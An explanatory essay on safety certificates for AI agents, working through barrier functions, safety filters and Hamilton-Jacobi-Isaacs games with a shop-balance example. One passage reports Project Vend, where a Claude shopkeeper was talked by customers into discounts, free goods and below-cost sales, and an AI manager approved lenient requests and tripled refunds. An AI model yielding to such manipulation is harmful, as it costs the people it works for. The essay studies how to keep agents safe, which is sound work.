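# Modelling markets, users and other software as worst-case opponents in AI safety certificates

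## Safety certificates and the third parties they must make assumptions about

A safety certificate is a proof that a system stays out of forbidden states as long as stated assumptions hold. The idea comes from control engineering, where aircraft, cars and robots must avoid collisions despite wind, worn motors and other traffic. Some researchers now want similar proofs for AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, such as by placing orders or moving money. An agent shares its environment with customers, market participants and other programs that it does not control. Any proof about the agent must make some assumption about what these third parties will do. A designer might treat them as random noise, assume that their effect stays below a certain size, or treat them as opponents who watch the agent and do whatever harms it most. This choice determines how useful the proof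 is and how much freedom the agent keeps.

For example, an AI agent might run an online shop and manage its account, whose balance must never fall below $1,000. Each day the agent decides how much to spend on stock. Customers buy items at $20 each and may return them within 30 days for a full refund. Suppliers change their prices, and other programs, such as automated buyers and the payment processor's software, place orders and add charges.

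### State, failure set and safe set

The state of a system is a list of quantities sufficient to predict its future behaviour. If we leave out suppliers and other programs for now, the account's state consists of its balance *b* and the total *r* of recent sales that customers could still return. The failure set contains the states the agent must never enter, which here are all states with *b* below 1,000.

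A state can be outside the failure set and still be unsafe. Suppose the balance is $1,150 and customers could still return $400 worth of goods. The account has not failed yet, but eight returns would take it below the floor, and the agent has no move that prevents them. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) give the example of a drone that flies toward an obstacle too fast to turn away, which is unsafe well before it hits anything. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which the agent can avoid the failure set against every behaviour the model allows.

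Engineers use forward invariance, the property that a system which starts in a set never leaves it, because they can't check an infinite future step by step. If the agent has a move from every state in the set that keeps the system there whatever the third parties do, it can keep the system in the set indefinitely, because the same argument applies at each later step.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, put this in the form of a function *h* of the state. Wherever *h* is zero or more, the state must lie outside the failure set, and from each such state the agent must be able to keep *h* from dropping below zero. For the shop, such a function is easy to write down:

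*h* = *b* − *r* − 1,000

This is the money left above the floor if every customer entitled to a refund claimed it. Since *r* cannot be negative, *h* ≥ 0 implies *b* ≥ 1,000. A refund lowers *b* and *r* by the same amount, and a sale raises them by the same amount, so neither changes *h*. When the 30-day refund period on a sale ends, *r* falls and *h* rises. Only the agent's own spending can lower *h*, so an agent that never spends more than *h* stays in the safe set. No larger safe set exists in this model, because if *h* were below zero, the customers could all claim refunds at once and take *b* below 1,000.

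The proof assumes that a refund never costs the shop more than the customer paid. If the payment processor adds a $15 fee to every disputed payment, each dispute lowers *h* by $15, and the algebra, though still correct, no longer describes the account.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

A control barrier function is a certificate that also limits how fast the agent may approach the boundary of the safe set. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the agent must always have an action for which d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The smaller the remaining margin, the more slowly the agent may use it up. A daily version for the shop might let the agent spend at most half its margin each day, so with $400 in hand it could spend $200 today and, if nothing else changed, $100 tomorrow. Such a function is easy to use but hard to find, because no general recipe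 exists, and the functions engineers do find often mark out less than the largest safe set.

A safety filter applies a certificate while the agent runs. Hsu and colleagues identify three parts in a wide range of existing designs. A monitor checks each action the agent proposes. A fallback policy aims only at safety, which for the shop means buying no stock. An override changes any proposed action that would lead to a state from which the fallback could no longer keep the system safe. Some filters switch to the fallback outright, so if the agent proposes a $500 order with $400 of margin, the shop orders nothing. Others make the smallest change that restores safety and cut the order to $400.

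Safety filters are attractive for AI because they work regardless of what produces the proposals. The agent can be a language model whose reasoning nobody understands, as long as the monitor and the fallback are sound. Hsu and colleagues show that a filter built on the largest safe set reduces performance no more than the safety requirement itself does. But nobody can compute that set for most systems of practical interest, and filters built on smaller safe sets can be too restrictive to be useful. A robot can stay safe by never moving, and a shop can protect its balance by buying no stock. Early driverless prototypes would take the off-ramp when they couldn't find a safe way to merge onto a busy highway.

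### Three models of the same customers

Suppose the balance is $3,400 and 100 customers have each bought a $20 item that they can still return. How much may the agent spend?

A designer who models customers as noise needs a probability distribution. If each buyer returns the item with probability 5 per cent, independently of the others, five returns are typical and the probability of more than twelve is below 0.2 per cent. A reserve of $240 covers twelve returns and leaves $2,160 to spend. This calculation depends on the buyers acting independently, and a faulty batch, or a popular post on how to get money back, would make them act together.

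The designer can also assume a limit instead of probabilities, such as at most 20 of the 100 buyers returning their item, because the shop has never had more. Any pattern of returns within that limit may occur. The reserve rises to $400 and the agent may spend $2,000.

An opponent watches the balance, waits until the agent has spent, and then has every buyer claim at once. Only the refund rule limits it. The agent must now reserve the full $2,000 and may spend $400, the value of *h* in this state.

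A size limit and an opponent can be mathematically equivalent. Once the agent's policy is fixed, anything an opponent does within the limit is one of the sequences the limit already permits, so a proof that covers all the sequences also covers the opponent. In practice, the two differ mostly in where the limit comes from. The figure of 20 returns is a record of customers who had no particular wish to harm the shop, whereas a designer who expects an opponent bases the limit on what customers are able to do. The method of calculation also differs. Wang and colleagues describe techniques that bound the effect of a disturbance separately from the agent's own choices, or that push a whole set of possible disturbances forward through the model. Treating the disturbance as an adversary turns the problem into a game, whose solution gives the largest set that the agent can defend.

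The model also represents all 100 customers as a single imaginary opponent, which assumes that these strangers coordinate perfectly and all want to ruin the shop. That is much too pessimistic for most shops, though perhaps not for one whose refund loophole has just become public.

### Action bounds and operating conditions

A certificate must limit what even a worst-case opponent can do, because no state would be safe if customers could withdraw any sum at will. This limit, the action bound, is the set of actions the certificate assumes a third party may take in a given state. In the shop it is the refund rule: customers may claim up to *r*, which changes from day to day. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) use such a bound for the people who talk to an AI system, and they count financial ruin among the failures to avoid. Their bound can include everything a person could physically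 do, or only what a person would normally do. A designer could, for instance, assume that users never knowingly harm themselves.

Deciding how widely to set the bounds on possible disturbances is an old dilemma in robotics. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) point out that wide bounds shrink the safe set and leave a learning robot little room, while bounds that are too tight may leave the real system outside the guarantee. They tested a way to manage this on a small quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. When they switched on a fan, the aircraft met a disturbance it had not experienced before, of a kind that can drive it into the ground even under a policy designed for the worst case. With their check running, the aircraft compared its motion with the model's predictions,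 detected the mismatch and kept away from the region where the model had become unreliable.

The action bound is one of the conditions under which a certificate is meant to hold. Engineers call the full set of conditions the operational design domain. The term comes from automated driving, where it covers such things as geography, time of day and the presence of certain kinds of traffic (BSI, *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). Newer work uses the term more broadly. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), the domain is the set of assumptions that make the safety monitor valid, including the equations of motion, the permitted disturbances and the perception software. Hsu and colleagues add the behaviour of nearby agents. A guarantee of this type rules out only a specified kind of failure, and only while the listed conditions hold. Hsu and colleagues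 use this point to answer the common complaint that formal guarantees amount to a promise of absolute safety, which is an impossible standard.

That answer depends on noticing when the conditions stop holding. Under guidance from the University of York, an automated vehicle must detect that it has left its operating domain and then reach a safe state, by handing over to a driver or by some other route. A car can often detect this because rain and road type are visible. The condition that customers do not coordinate their refunds is much harder to monitor. The first clear sign that it has failed may be the refund claims themselves, which arrive after the agent has spent the money.

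### Where third parties sit in a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this reasoning from robots to AI systems in general. It divides a guarantee into a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. For the shop, the specification is the $1,000 floor, and the verifier performs the short check that *h* cannot fall below zero. Everything about customers, suppliers and payment software belongs in the world model. Similarly, in two of the paper's own examples, the world model for translating computer code includes what an attacker can and cannot do, and the world model for driving includes models of other road users.

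The world model is also the part most likely to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers may be unable to write accurate models of human users or the world economy by hand, and they doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and open to inspection. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check every one, without assigning probabilities. This amounts to an action bound. They allow rigour to vary within one system, so a designer could model the sensors very strictly and the people much more loosely. The top level of their scale uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. The shop could never meet that standard, because in some possible world the bank empties the account.

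Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that a guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand per day, that is about 69 per cent over a year. The point about assumptions seems right, but the calculation is less reassuring when third parties are involved, because it needs ε to stay fixed and people who profit from the model's mistakes will look for them. The paper gives a milder example of the same problem. A million safe miles are weak evidence of an autonomous car's future safety if human drivers get used to such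 cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

AI agents already work among people who adapt in this way. In *Project Vend*, a trial that began in 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop for its staff. As in the account example, the instructions said that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and its sharpest loss came from metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes newer models, better tools and an AI manager placed over the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent. However, the manager was a second program that could affect the same balance, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds.

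The customers also changed their behaviour. They tired of asking for discounts, and some tried other things, such as buying gold bars below the market price or proposing a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, which US law forbids. These customers were employees of an AI company having fun, so the trial doesn't show how often ordinary shoppers would attack a shop. But it does show some of what customers can do, which an action bound has to cover. When the pranks slowed down, Anthropic handed the shop to Wall Street Journal reporters, who found new ways to get things for free. A distribution fitted to customer behaviour in the quiet weeks just before would have missed these.

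## How a reach-avoid game produces a safe set

The shop's safe set fitted on one line because the agent could stop spending at any moment and nothing else lowered its margin. Most systems respond more slowly. A car keeps rolling after the driver brakes, and a business that cancels its advertising still pays for the campaigns it has already booked. Other people keep acting during the delay, so a designer has to work out how the whole contest would play out from each starting state. The method comes from Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit problems in the early 1950s and coined the term "differential games" for contests in which two players steer the same moving system. Bernhard (2015) reports in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* that most researchers ignored this work until Isaacs published a book on it.

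### A shop with momentum

Let *x* be the shop's balance above its $1,000 floor, in units of $100, and let *v* be the rate at which *x* changes, in units per day. At *v* = −10, the shop is losing $1,000 a day. The agent can change *x* only through *v*, by winding down standing orders and advertising or building them up again. An opponent, representing all the customers, suppliers and other programs, also affects *v*. The rate *v* changes at the rate *u* + *d*, where the agent chooses *u* from −6 to 6 and the opponent chooses *d* from −2 to 2. The opponent's range is the action bound. The failure set contains every state with *x* below zero.

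The state *z* is the pair (*x*, *v*). The dynamics are a function *f*(*z*, *u*, *d*) that describes how the state changes when the two players choose *u* and *d*. The function gives the next state in a model that advances in steps, and the state's rate of change in continuous time. For the shop in continuous time, this rate is (*v*, *u* + *d*).

### From a yes-or-no question to a number

Isaacs called a contest with a yes-or-no outcome a game of kind, and one with a numerical score a game of degree. Safety is a game of kind, since the balance either falls below the floor or doesn't. Games of degree are easier to compute, and Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain how to turn a game of kind into a game of degree. The designer picks a margin function *g*(*z*) that is negative inside the failure set and zero or more outside it. A common choice is the distance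 to the edge of the failure set, with a minus sign inside. For the shop, *g*(*z*) is *x*.

The score of each possible future is the smallest margin that occurs along it. The agent tries to maximize this score, and the opponent tries to minimize it. The value function *V*(*z*) is the score that results when both play optimally from state *z*. If *V*(*z*) ≥ 0, the agent can stay out of the failure set forever; otherwise, the opponent can force a failure. The states with *V*(*z*) ≥ 0 therefore form the largest possible safe set. *V* also measures the margin the agent can guarantee, so *V* = 3 means that the agent can always keep at least $300 above the floor.

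Most differential games add up a score over time, so a good week can make up for a bad one. Taking the smallest margin instead means that a shop that spends one afternoon below its floor has failed, however well it does for the rest of the year.

### The Isaacs equation in steps

For a model that advances in steps, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, obtain the value function from the Isaacs equation:

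*V*(*z*) = min { *g*(*z*), max over *u* of [ min over *d* of *V*(*f*(*z*, *u*, *d*)) ] }

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. If a step is one day, *f*(*z*, *u*, *d*) is tomorrow's state, and *V* of that state is the margin the agent can guarantee from tomorrow onward. The minimum over *d* means the opponent picks the worst state available for tomorrow, given the agent's choice. The maximum over *u* means the agent chooses with this reply in mind. The outer minimum takes the smaller of the result and today's margin, because a good margin from tomorrow onward cannot undo a failure today.

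Since *V* appears on both sides of the equation, a computer usually finds it by starting with *V* = *g* and calculating the right-hand side for every state. It then uses the results as the new *V* and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

The same computation works directly on sets. The computer starts with every state outside the failure set and removes those from which the opponent can force the system out of the current set at the next step. Some of the remaining states may have been safe only because the system could move from them to states just removed, so the computer repeats the check until a round removes nothing. The states left form the largest safe set, which mathematicians call the discriminating kernel, or the viability kernel when there is no opponent.

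Liniger and van Gool (2020), in *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving using an Adversarial Road Model*, used this pruning procedure with the road as the opponent. A car's planning software has information about only a short stretch of the road ahead, so they let an imaginary player choose the curvature beyond it, up to a fixed limit. They also found a smaller safe set by hand, made up of states in which the car drives parallel to the lane and slowly enough for the sharpest permitted bend. A round of pruning removes nothing from this set, so it is a valid certificate, though not the largest one. In simulation, planners that used either set finished drives on city and country roads with only a short lookahead, where the standard alternatives failed.

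For the shop, suppose that both players fix their choices for a whole day and that the bank checks the balance at midnight. The agent's best choice is *u* = 6 and the opponent's is *d* = −2, so the rate *v* rises by 4 each day. If *v* starts at −10, it rises to −6 over the first day and averages −8, so the balance falls by 8 units. The first round of pruning therefore removes every state at *v* = −10 whose balance is less than 8 units above the floor. On the second day *v* rises from −6 to −2 and the balance falls by another 4 units, which raises the requirement to 12. On the third day *v* rises from −2 to 2, so the balance ends the day where it began and the requirement stays at 12. The table gives the balance above the floor that the shop needs after each round, in units of $100.

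| Rate of change *v* | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| −10 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12.5 |
| −14 | 0 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 24.5 |

The last column exceeds the final round by half a unit in each row. On the last day of the fall, the balance sinks until noon and recovers by midnight, so a proof that covers only midnight balances misses a dip of $50. If the bank can act at any moment, the designer needs either an extra allowance for what happens between steps or a continuous-time model.

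### The continuous version, worked in full

As the steps get shorter, the Isaacs equation turns into a condition on slopes. Let ∇*V*, the gradient, be the list of rates at which *V* changes as each state variable changes. Over a very short time *s*, *V* changes by about *s* times ∇*V* · *f*, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The condition is:

min { *g*(*z*) − *V*(*z*), max over *u* of [ min over *d* of ∇*V*(*z*) · *f*(*z*, *u*, *d*) ] } = 0

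This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. Wang and colleagues give the version without an opponent, and the minimum over *d* adds the opponent. They begin with a guarantee that lasts only for a time *t*, where the second term also contains −∂*V*/∂*t*, and *V* equals *g* when *t* is zero. For many systems *V* stops changing as *t* grows, so the extra term disappears.

The outer minimum is zero when at least one term is zero and neither is negative. If the first term is zero, the margin will never be smaller than it is now. Otherwise the second term, known as the Hamiltonian, is zero, and the guaranteed margin stays constant while both sides play their best.

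Value functions often have kinks, where no gradient exists. *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) recounts that Isaacs arrived at the equation by intuition, and that a full justification came only decades later, with viscosity solutions, which can have kinks.

The shop is simple enough to solve without the equation. Suppose *v* is negative, and let the agent always choose *u* = 6. Whatever the opponent does, *v* rises by at least 4 per day, so after *t* days the balance is at least

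*x* + *vt* + 2*t*²

This expression is smallest at *t* = −*v*/4, where it equals *x* − *v*²/8, so the agent never falls below the floor if *x* is at least *v*²/8.

Now let the opponent always choose *d* = −2. Whatever the agent does, *v* rises by at most 4 per day, so at time −*v*/4 the balance is at most *x* − *v*²/8. If *x* is less than *v*²/8, the shop has failed by then. Together, the two halves show that for negative *v* the state is safe exactly when

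*x* ≥ *v*² / (2(6 − 2)) = *v*²/8

When *v* is zero or more, *u* = 6 keeps the balance from ever falling, and any *x* ≥ 0 is safe.

At *v* = −10 the shop needs a reserve of 12.5 units, or $1,250 above its floor. With no opponent, the agent could use its full limit of 6, and the reserve would be 100/12, or about 8.3 units. An opponent whose limit is a third of the agent's raises the reserve by half, because the reserve depends on the difference between the two limits. The reserve grows without bound as the opponent's limit approaches the agent's.

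The value function is *V* = *x* − *v*²/8 for negative *v* and *V* = *x* otherwise, and it passes the test above. For negative *v* the gradient is (1, −*v*/4), so the second term is *v* + (−*v*/4)(*u* + *d*). With *u* = 6 and *d* = −2, this equals *v* − *v* = 0. The first term is *v*²/8, which is positive, so the minimum of the two terms is zero, as required.

The gradient also determines the agent's fallback policy. Its second entry is positive whenever the balance is falling, so a larger *u* is always safer and the fallback is to use the largest *u* available. The agent needs this policy only at the edge of the safe set. With 20 units in hand at *v* = −10, it can choose any *u* for a while.

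### Adding a target

An agent that does nothing useful can satisfy a certificate that covers only the failure set. In a reach-avoid game, the agent must also reach a target, and the opponent wins by keeping it away or by driving it into the failure set first. The standard treatment is *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009; journal version 2011). It represents the target with one function and the failure set with another, and combines them into a single value function that solves a variational inequality much like the one above. The sign convention is reversed, so the agent tries to minimize the value and wins if it is zero or less. Some earlier methods had numerical problems because the Hamiltonian could be discontinuous. In this formulation, both the value function and the Hamiltonian are continuous, and existing software can solve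 the problem.

In steps, and with the signs used for the shop, the equation takes the form given by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*:

*V*(*z*) = min { *g*(*z*), max { *ℓ*(*z*), max over *u* of [ min over *d* of *V*(*f*(*z*, *u*, *d*)) ] } }

Here *ℓ*(*z*) is zero or more inside the target and negative outside it. At every step, the new maximum lets the agent stop and take the score *ℓ*(*z*), or carry on and try for a better one. The outer minimum still counts any visit to the failure set along the way.

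Margellos and Lygeros distinguish between being in the target at a set time and reaching it at any point before a deadline. Suppose the shop must have 20 units at the end of the third day to pay a supplier, and *v* is −10 now. Even with best play, the balance changes by −30 + 18 = −12 units over three days, so the agent needs 32 units today, compared with 12.5 for the floor alone. If it only had to hold 20 units at some moment during the three days, 20 today would be enough, because it would meet the condition at the start. For this second type of task, Margellos and Lygeros give the agent an additional input between 0 and 1 that multiplies the dynamics. The agent sets it to zero on arrival, which freezes the system inside the target. They tried the method on two aircraft that had to pass through assigned windows of space and time, in wind, without coming too close to each other.

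A real system keeps running after it reaches its target. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, point out that a reach-avoid task imposes its constraint only until the agent reaches the target, and that staying safe to the end is a separate task that the reach-avoid form cannot express. They propose a more general task that includes both. A simpler remedy is to choose a target from which the agent can remain safe. For the shop, this means requiring *x* ≥ *v*²/8 as well as 20 units in hand, because an agent could meet the original specification by paying its supplier and then go bankrupt.

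### Who sees whose move

The Isaacs equation puts the maximum over *u* outside the minimum over *d*, so the agent chooses first and the opponent sees that choice before replying. The rule for which player sees the other's current move before choosing is called the information order.

When players act in steps, the order of moves can determine which states are safe. Suppose an agent must keep its stock of some item within 1 unit of a set level, and the agent and its opponent can each change the stock by up to 2 units a day. If the agent moves second, it can cancel any change the opponent makes, so every state within the limit is safe. If the agent moves first, the opponent can then push the stock past the limit from any level the agent chose, so no state is safe.

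If both sides instead act every hour, each with a twenty-fourth of its daily range, the advantage of moving last is only a twelfth of a unit, which the agent can correct an hour later. Every state within the limit is then safe again, whichever side moves first.

Moving first is harder to define in continuous time. Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) explain in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* that an agent which observes the state at all times detects the effect of a disturbance at once and can respond arbitrarily fast. The usual solution is to give the opponent a non-anticipative strategy, which is a rule that assigns a reply to every possible course of action by the agent. If two courses of action are the same up to some moment, the replies must also be the same up to that moment, so the opponent can use what the agent is doing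 now but not what it will do later.

This advantage is reasonable even for an opponent that stands for wind, or for customers who have never heard of the agent. As with the limit on returns, the proof has to cover the worst permitted sequence anyway, and Bansal and colleagues note that this sequence can occur without anyone reacting to the agent.

The order makes no difference in continuous time if the game satisfies Isaacs' condition. For every state *z* and every list of numbers *p* that could serve as a gradient, it requires that

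max over *u* of [ min over *d* of *p* · *f*(*z*, *u*, *d*) ] = min over *d* of [ max over *u* of *p* · *f*(*z*, *u*, *d*) ]

The condition holds whenever the two players' effects are added together, because each player can then optimise its own part without knowing the other's choice. The shop is an example, since *u* and *d* enter as a sum. Bernhard notes that the condition also holds for any pursuit in which each side controls only its own movement.

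It can fail when the effect of one player's choice depends on the other's. Suppose the shop has two accounts, the agent can keep only one funded at a time, and the opponent chooses which to draw on. Whoever moves second always wins, and faster reactions don't help.

In *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012) show that such a game has a single value if both players choose at random, independently of each other, over shorter and shorter intervals. But that value is an average over the random choices, and it relies on the opponent acting without seeing the agent's draw. A payment processor that can read both balances before it takes its fee would break this assumption. Giving the opponent the second move is safer, and it doesn't change the value when Isaacs' condition holds.

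Published formulas differ on this point. Margellos and Lygeros give the non-anticipative strategy to the agent. Liniger and van Gool let the car see the curvature before it steers, which is reasonable because a driver can see the bend. A shop usually learns of a refund after it has spent the money, so a designer who copied either convention for a shop could compute a safe set that is too large.

### Computing the value function

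Few games have a solution as short as the shop's. The standard method stores *V* on a grid that covers the state space and updates it point by point. With 100 points per variable, the shop's two variables need 10,000 points, three variables need a million and six need a trillion. Estimates of the practical limit have risen from fewer than four variables (Kaynama and colleagues, 2013) to five or six (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

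A designer can sometimes avoid the grid by accepting a smaller safe set. For systems with linear dynamics, Kaynama and colleagues approximate the discriminating kernel with ellipsoids, using computation that grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables. They applied the method to a quadrotor model with twelve variables. Every ellipsoid lies inside the true kernel, so the result is conservative (it rejects some safe states) but sound (it never calls a state safe when a permitted disturbance leads to failure). Customers and markets rarely follow linear equations, though, so this method has limited use for an agent like the shopkeeper.

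Neural networks can handle many more variables. In 2023 Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac introduced ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), which trains two networks against each other in simulation. One controls the agent and is trained to keep it safe, while the other chooses the disturbance and is trained to cause a failure. A third network, the critic, learns to estimate the value function from the simulated runs. Training adjusts its estimates until they nearly satisfy the Isaacs equation at the sampled states.

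This kind of training can cycle, with the agent learning to counter one attack and then forgetting how when the opponent switches to another. MAGICS, the method of Wang, Hu and colleagues, addresses this by fixing an order among the networks. The critic leads, the agent follows and the opponent comes last, which matches the opponent's advantage in the Isaacs equation. The opponent also learns at a faster rate than the agent to keep up with changes in the agent's policy, and the critic's updates account for how both will respond. Training then provably converges if it starts close enough to a solution. In tests on a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, the resulting policy withstood tugging forces better than one trained without the game.

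Oh and colleagues extended the approach to systems whose equations are unknown. Their critic scores a state together with both players' choices, so a filter can check a proposed action without a formula for the next state. On a pendulum, which is simple enough for the exact safe set to be computed, they recovered nearly all of it. They then simulated a 36-variable walking robot against an opponent trained to make it fail. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with their filter, in 38 per cent with a filter that switches abruptly to the fallback, and in 16 per cent with no filter.

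In their guide to choosing a method, Wang and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training these systems use, when the designer can run a system but has no equations for it. This is often the case with third-party systems such as payment software and trading platforms.

Oh and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the system safe when it uses the exact solution of the Isaacs equation. Their network only approximates that solution, so the proof doesn't cover the learned filter. In the shop example, if the network's estimate were half a unit too high at *v* = −10, the filter would label a balance of 12.1 units safe, even though the opponent can push the balance below the floor from there.

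If the trained agent plays badly, the estimated safe set tends to be too small, which wastes opportunities but harms nobody. If the trained opponent plays badly, the set tends to be too large, and the training results don't reveal the error because they don't include attacks the opponent never discovered. Fifty trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent, and that limit applies only to the opponent used in the trials. Bernhard also points out that, for numerical methods in general, the best policy depends on the slopes of *V*, which an approximation can get wrong even when its values are nearly right.

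A learned function can serve as a certificate only after a separate check confirms that the safety condition holds at every state in the claimed set, for every action within the bound. This check requires much of the computation that using the network avoided.

Grid methods have become much faster on small problems. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver that runs on a single workstation graphics card. It recomputes a standard three-variable pursuit game 112 times a second with 51 grid points per variable, and a four-variable game 61 times a second with 31 per variable. This is roughly 6 to 17 times as fast as the widely used reference software on the same hardware.

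Designers used to compute the safe set once, in advance, and keep using it even if conditions changed. At these speeds, a system can recompute the set whenever its estimate of the disturbance changes. A shop could likewise recompute its action bound when refund claims start to rise. The fast mode uses lower numerical precision, which can change whether states in a thin band along the edge of the safe set are classified as safe. Weekly and Bayen advise treating that band as uncertain.

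The solver does not change how computation time grows with the number of variables. With 31 points per variable, each additional pair of variables multiplies the number of grid points by 961. Even if the time per point stayed the same and memory were sufficient, a solution that takes 16 milliseconds with four variables would take about 16 seconds with six, four hours with eight and five and a half months with ten. A designer who wants a grid-based proof for a business with dozens of suppliers and thousands of customers therefore has to summarise them in a few numbers, as the shop does with *x* and *v*, and then show that the summary omits nothing an opponent could use.

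## What a worst-case opponent guarantees that noise does not

A proof that covers every disturbance within a bound also covers an opponent with the same bound, so Bansal and colleagues can treat a disturbance as an adversary even when it doesn't react to anything. If the shop's designer calls the customers opponents but still assumes that at most 20 of the 100 will return their item, the reserve stays at $400.

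What each party knows when it acts must also stay the same. When the shop can fund only one of its two accounts, choosing at random helps only against third parties who can't see the choice before they act.

Modelling something as an opponent helps when the opponent replaces a probability distribution, or when thinking about an opponent leads the designer to set a wider bound that covers what people could do on purpose. If the bound and the order are already fixed, the word "opponent" adds nothing.

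### A reserve that has to last 20 steps

Suppose an agent's only decision is how large a reserve to hold at the start, and it holds 10 units. The reserve then changes by +1 or −1 at each of 20 steps, and the system fails if the reserve reaches zero.

If fair, independent coin flips decide the changes, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences. Of these, 21,700 fail by ending at zero or below. Others touch zero but end above it. Reversing the direction of every step after the first touch matches these one-to-one with the sequences that end below zero, so there are 6,196 of them. In total, 27,896 sequences fail, or about 2.7 per cent.

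An opponent with the same step size chooses −1 every time and empties the reserve in 10 steps. A designer who assumes a bounded disturbance rather than an opponent also cannot prove that the reserve will last, because the bound permits any sequence of +1s and −1s, and 1,024 of those sequences begin with ten losses.

| | Fair coin flips | Any sequence within the bound | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
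| What the designer must supply | Probabilities | Allowed changes | Allowed changes and information order |
| Outcome with 10 units, 20 steps | Fails 2.7% of the time | No certificate | Fails at step 10 |
| Reserve needed for 20 steps | 15 units for a risk below 0.1% | 21 units | 21 units |
| Reserve needed for 2,000 steps | About 150 units for a risk below 0.1% | 2,001 units | 2,001 units |

The opponent adds six units to the designer's loss over 20 steps and more than 1,800 over 2,000 steps. The difference grows because gains and losses from coin flips mostly cancel, while the losses an opponent causes add up. When the agent cannot respond, the designer has to accept this extra loss to get the stronger guarantee.

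If the agent can add one unit to the reserve at every step, the opponent can never reduce it, so any positive reserve, however small, lasts forever. A guarantee based on coin flips alone always needs a time limit, because fair flips that go on long enough will empty any reserve.

### Third parties who learn

The figure of 2.7 per cent depends on the coin being fair. Suppose the changes come from customers who gain a little whenever the reserve falls, and who gradually notice this. When 60 per cent of the steps are losses, the chance of failure within 20 steps is about 14 per cent. At 75 per cent it is 64 per cent, and once every step is a loss, failure is certain. A designer who relies on probabilities needs to know how far the share of losses has risen and how fast it is rising. The worst-case calculation doesn't need this information, because its answer is the same at every stage.

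It can do so because a third party that learns is, mathematically, a rule that turns past experience into the next action. Customers may copy each other, run experiments or train a neural network on the agent's behaviour. Whatever rule they follow, the proof covers the resulting sequence of actions if each action lies within the action bound. Learning only affects which permitted sequence occurs. Fisac and colleagues make the same point about skill, noting that an agent that can withstand an optimal adversary can also withstand every weaker one.

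Probabilistic guarantees lack this protection, even when they assume very little about the distribution. In conformal prediction, a popular method of this kind, the designer records many encounters, measures how far a predictor's forecasts of other people's movements missed in each, and finds a distance that covers most of the misses. With 99 recordings and a target of 90 per cent, that distance is the 90th smallest miss. The next miss then has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger, provided the new encounter is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling them all would not change the probabilities.

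Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that using the guarantee can break this condition. The recordings come from an agent that did not yet keep the extra distance. Once it does, the others around it change their behaviour in response, and the old recordings no longer describe them. Binny and Dixit therefore record new encounters, recalculate the distance and repeat. This process provably converges if both sides react weakly enough that each adjustment is smaller than the last.

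*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car's predictor ignored this reaction. The target was for 90 per cent of the pedestrian's paths to stay within the calculated distance of the forecast. The share fell to nearly zero for two methods that kept their original calibration. It also fell to nearly zero in the early rounds for a third method, which recalibrated after every round, but then recovered.

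The paper's method met the target throughout. Whenever the car changes its plan, the method increases the distance by the size of the change multiplied by a constant that bounds how strongly the pedestrian can react. This reintroduces a worst-case bound, now on people's reactions. The method also covers only a pedestrian who responds to the car's current behaviour. The simulated pedestrian has no memory of earlier encounters, so the experiment does not represent a person who spends a month learning what the car will tolerate.

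In a second simulation, the agent flew among five quadcopters whose training had penalised collisions, and it stayed safe in every test run under all four methods, including those without the correction. A calibrated probability may be good enough when third parties also want to avoid the failure. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider robust control, which has to cover every permissible path, overly conservative, and that seems right in a setting like this one.

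### What the guarantee still assumes

A worst-case proof doesn't need a theory of learning, but it still depends on assumptions about which channels third parties can act through, the size of the bound, the dynamics and the agent's observations.

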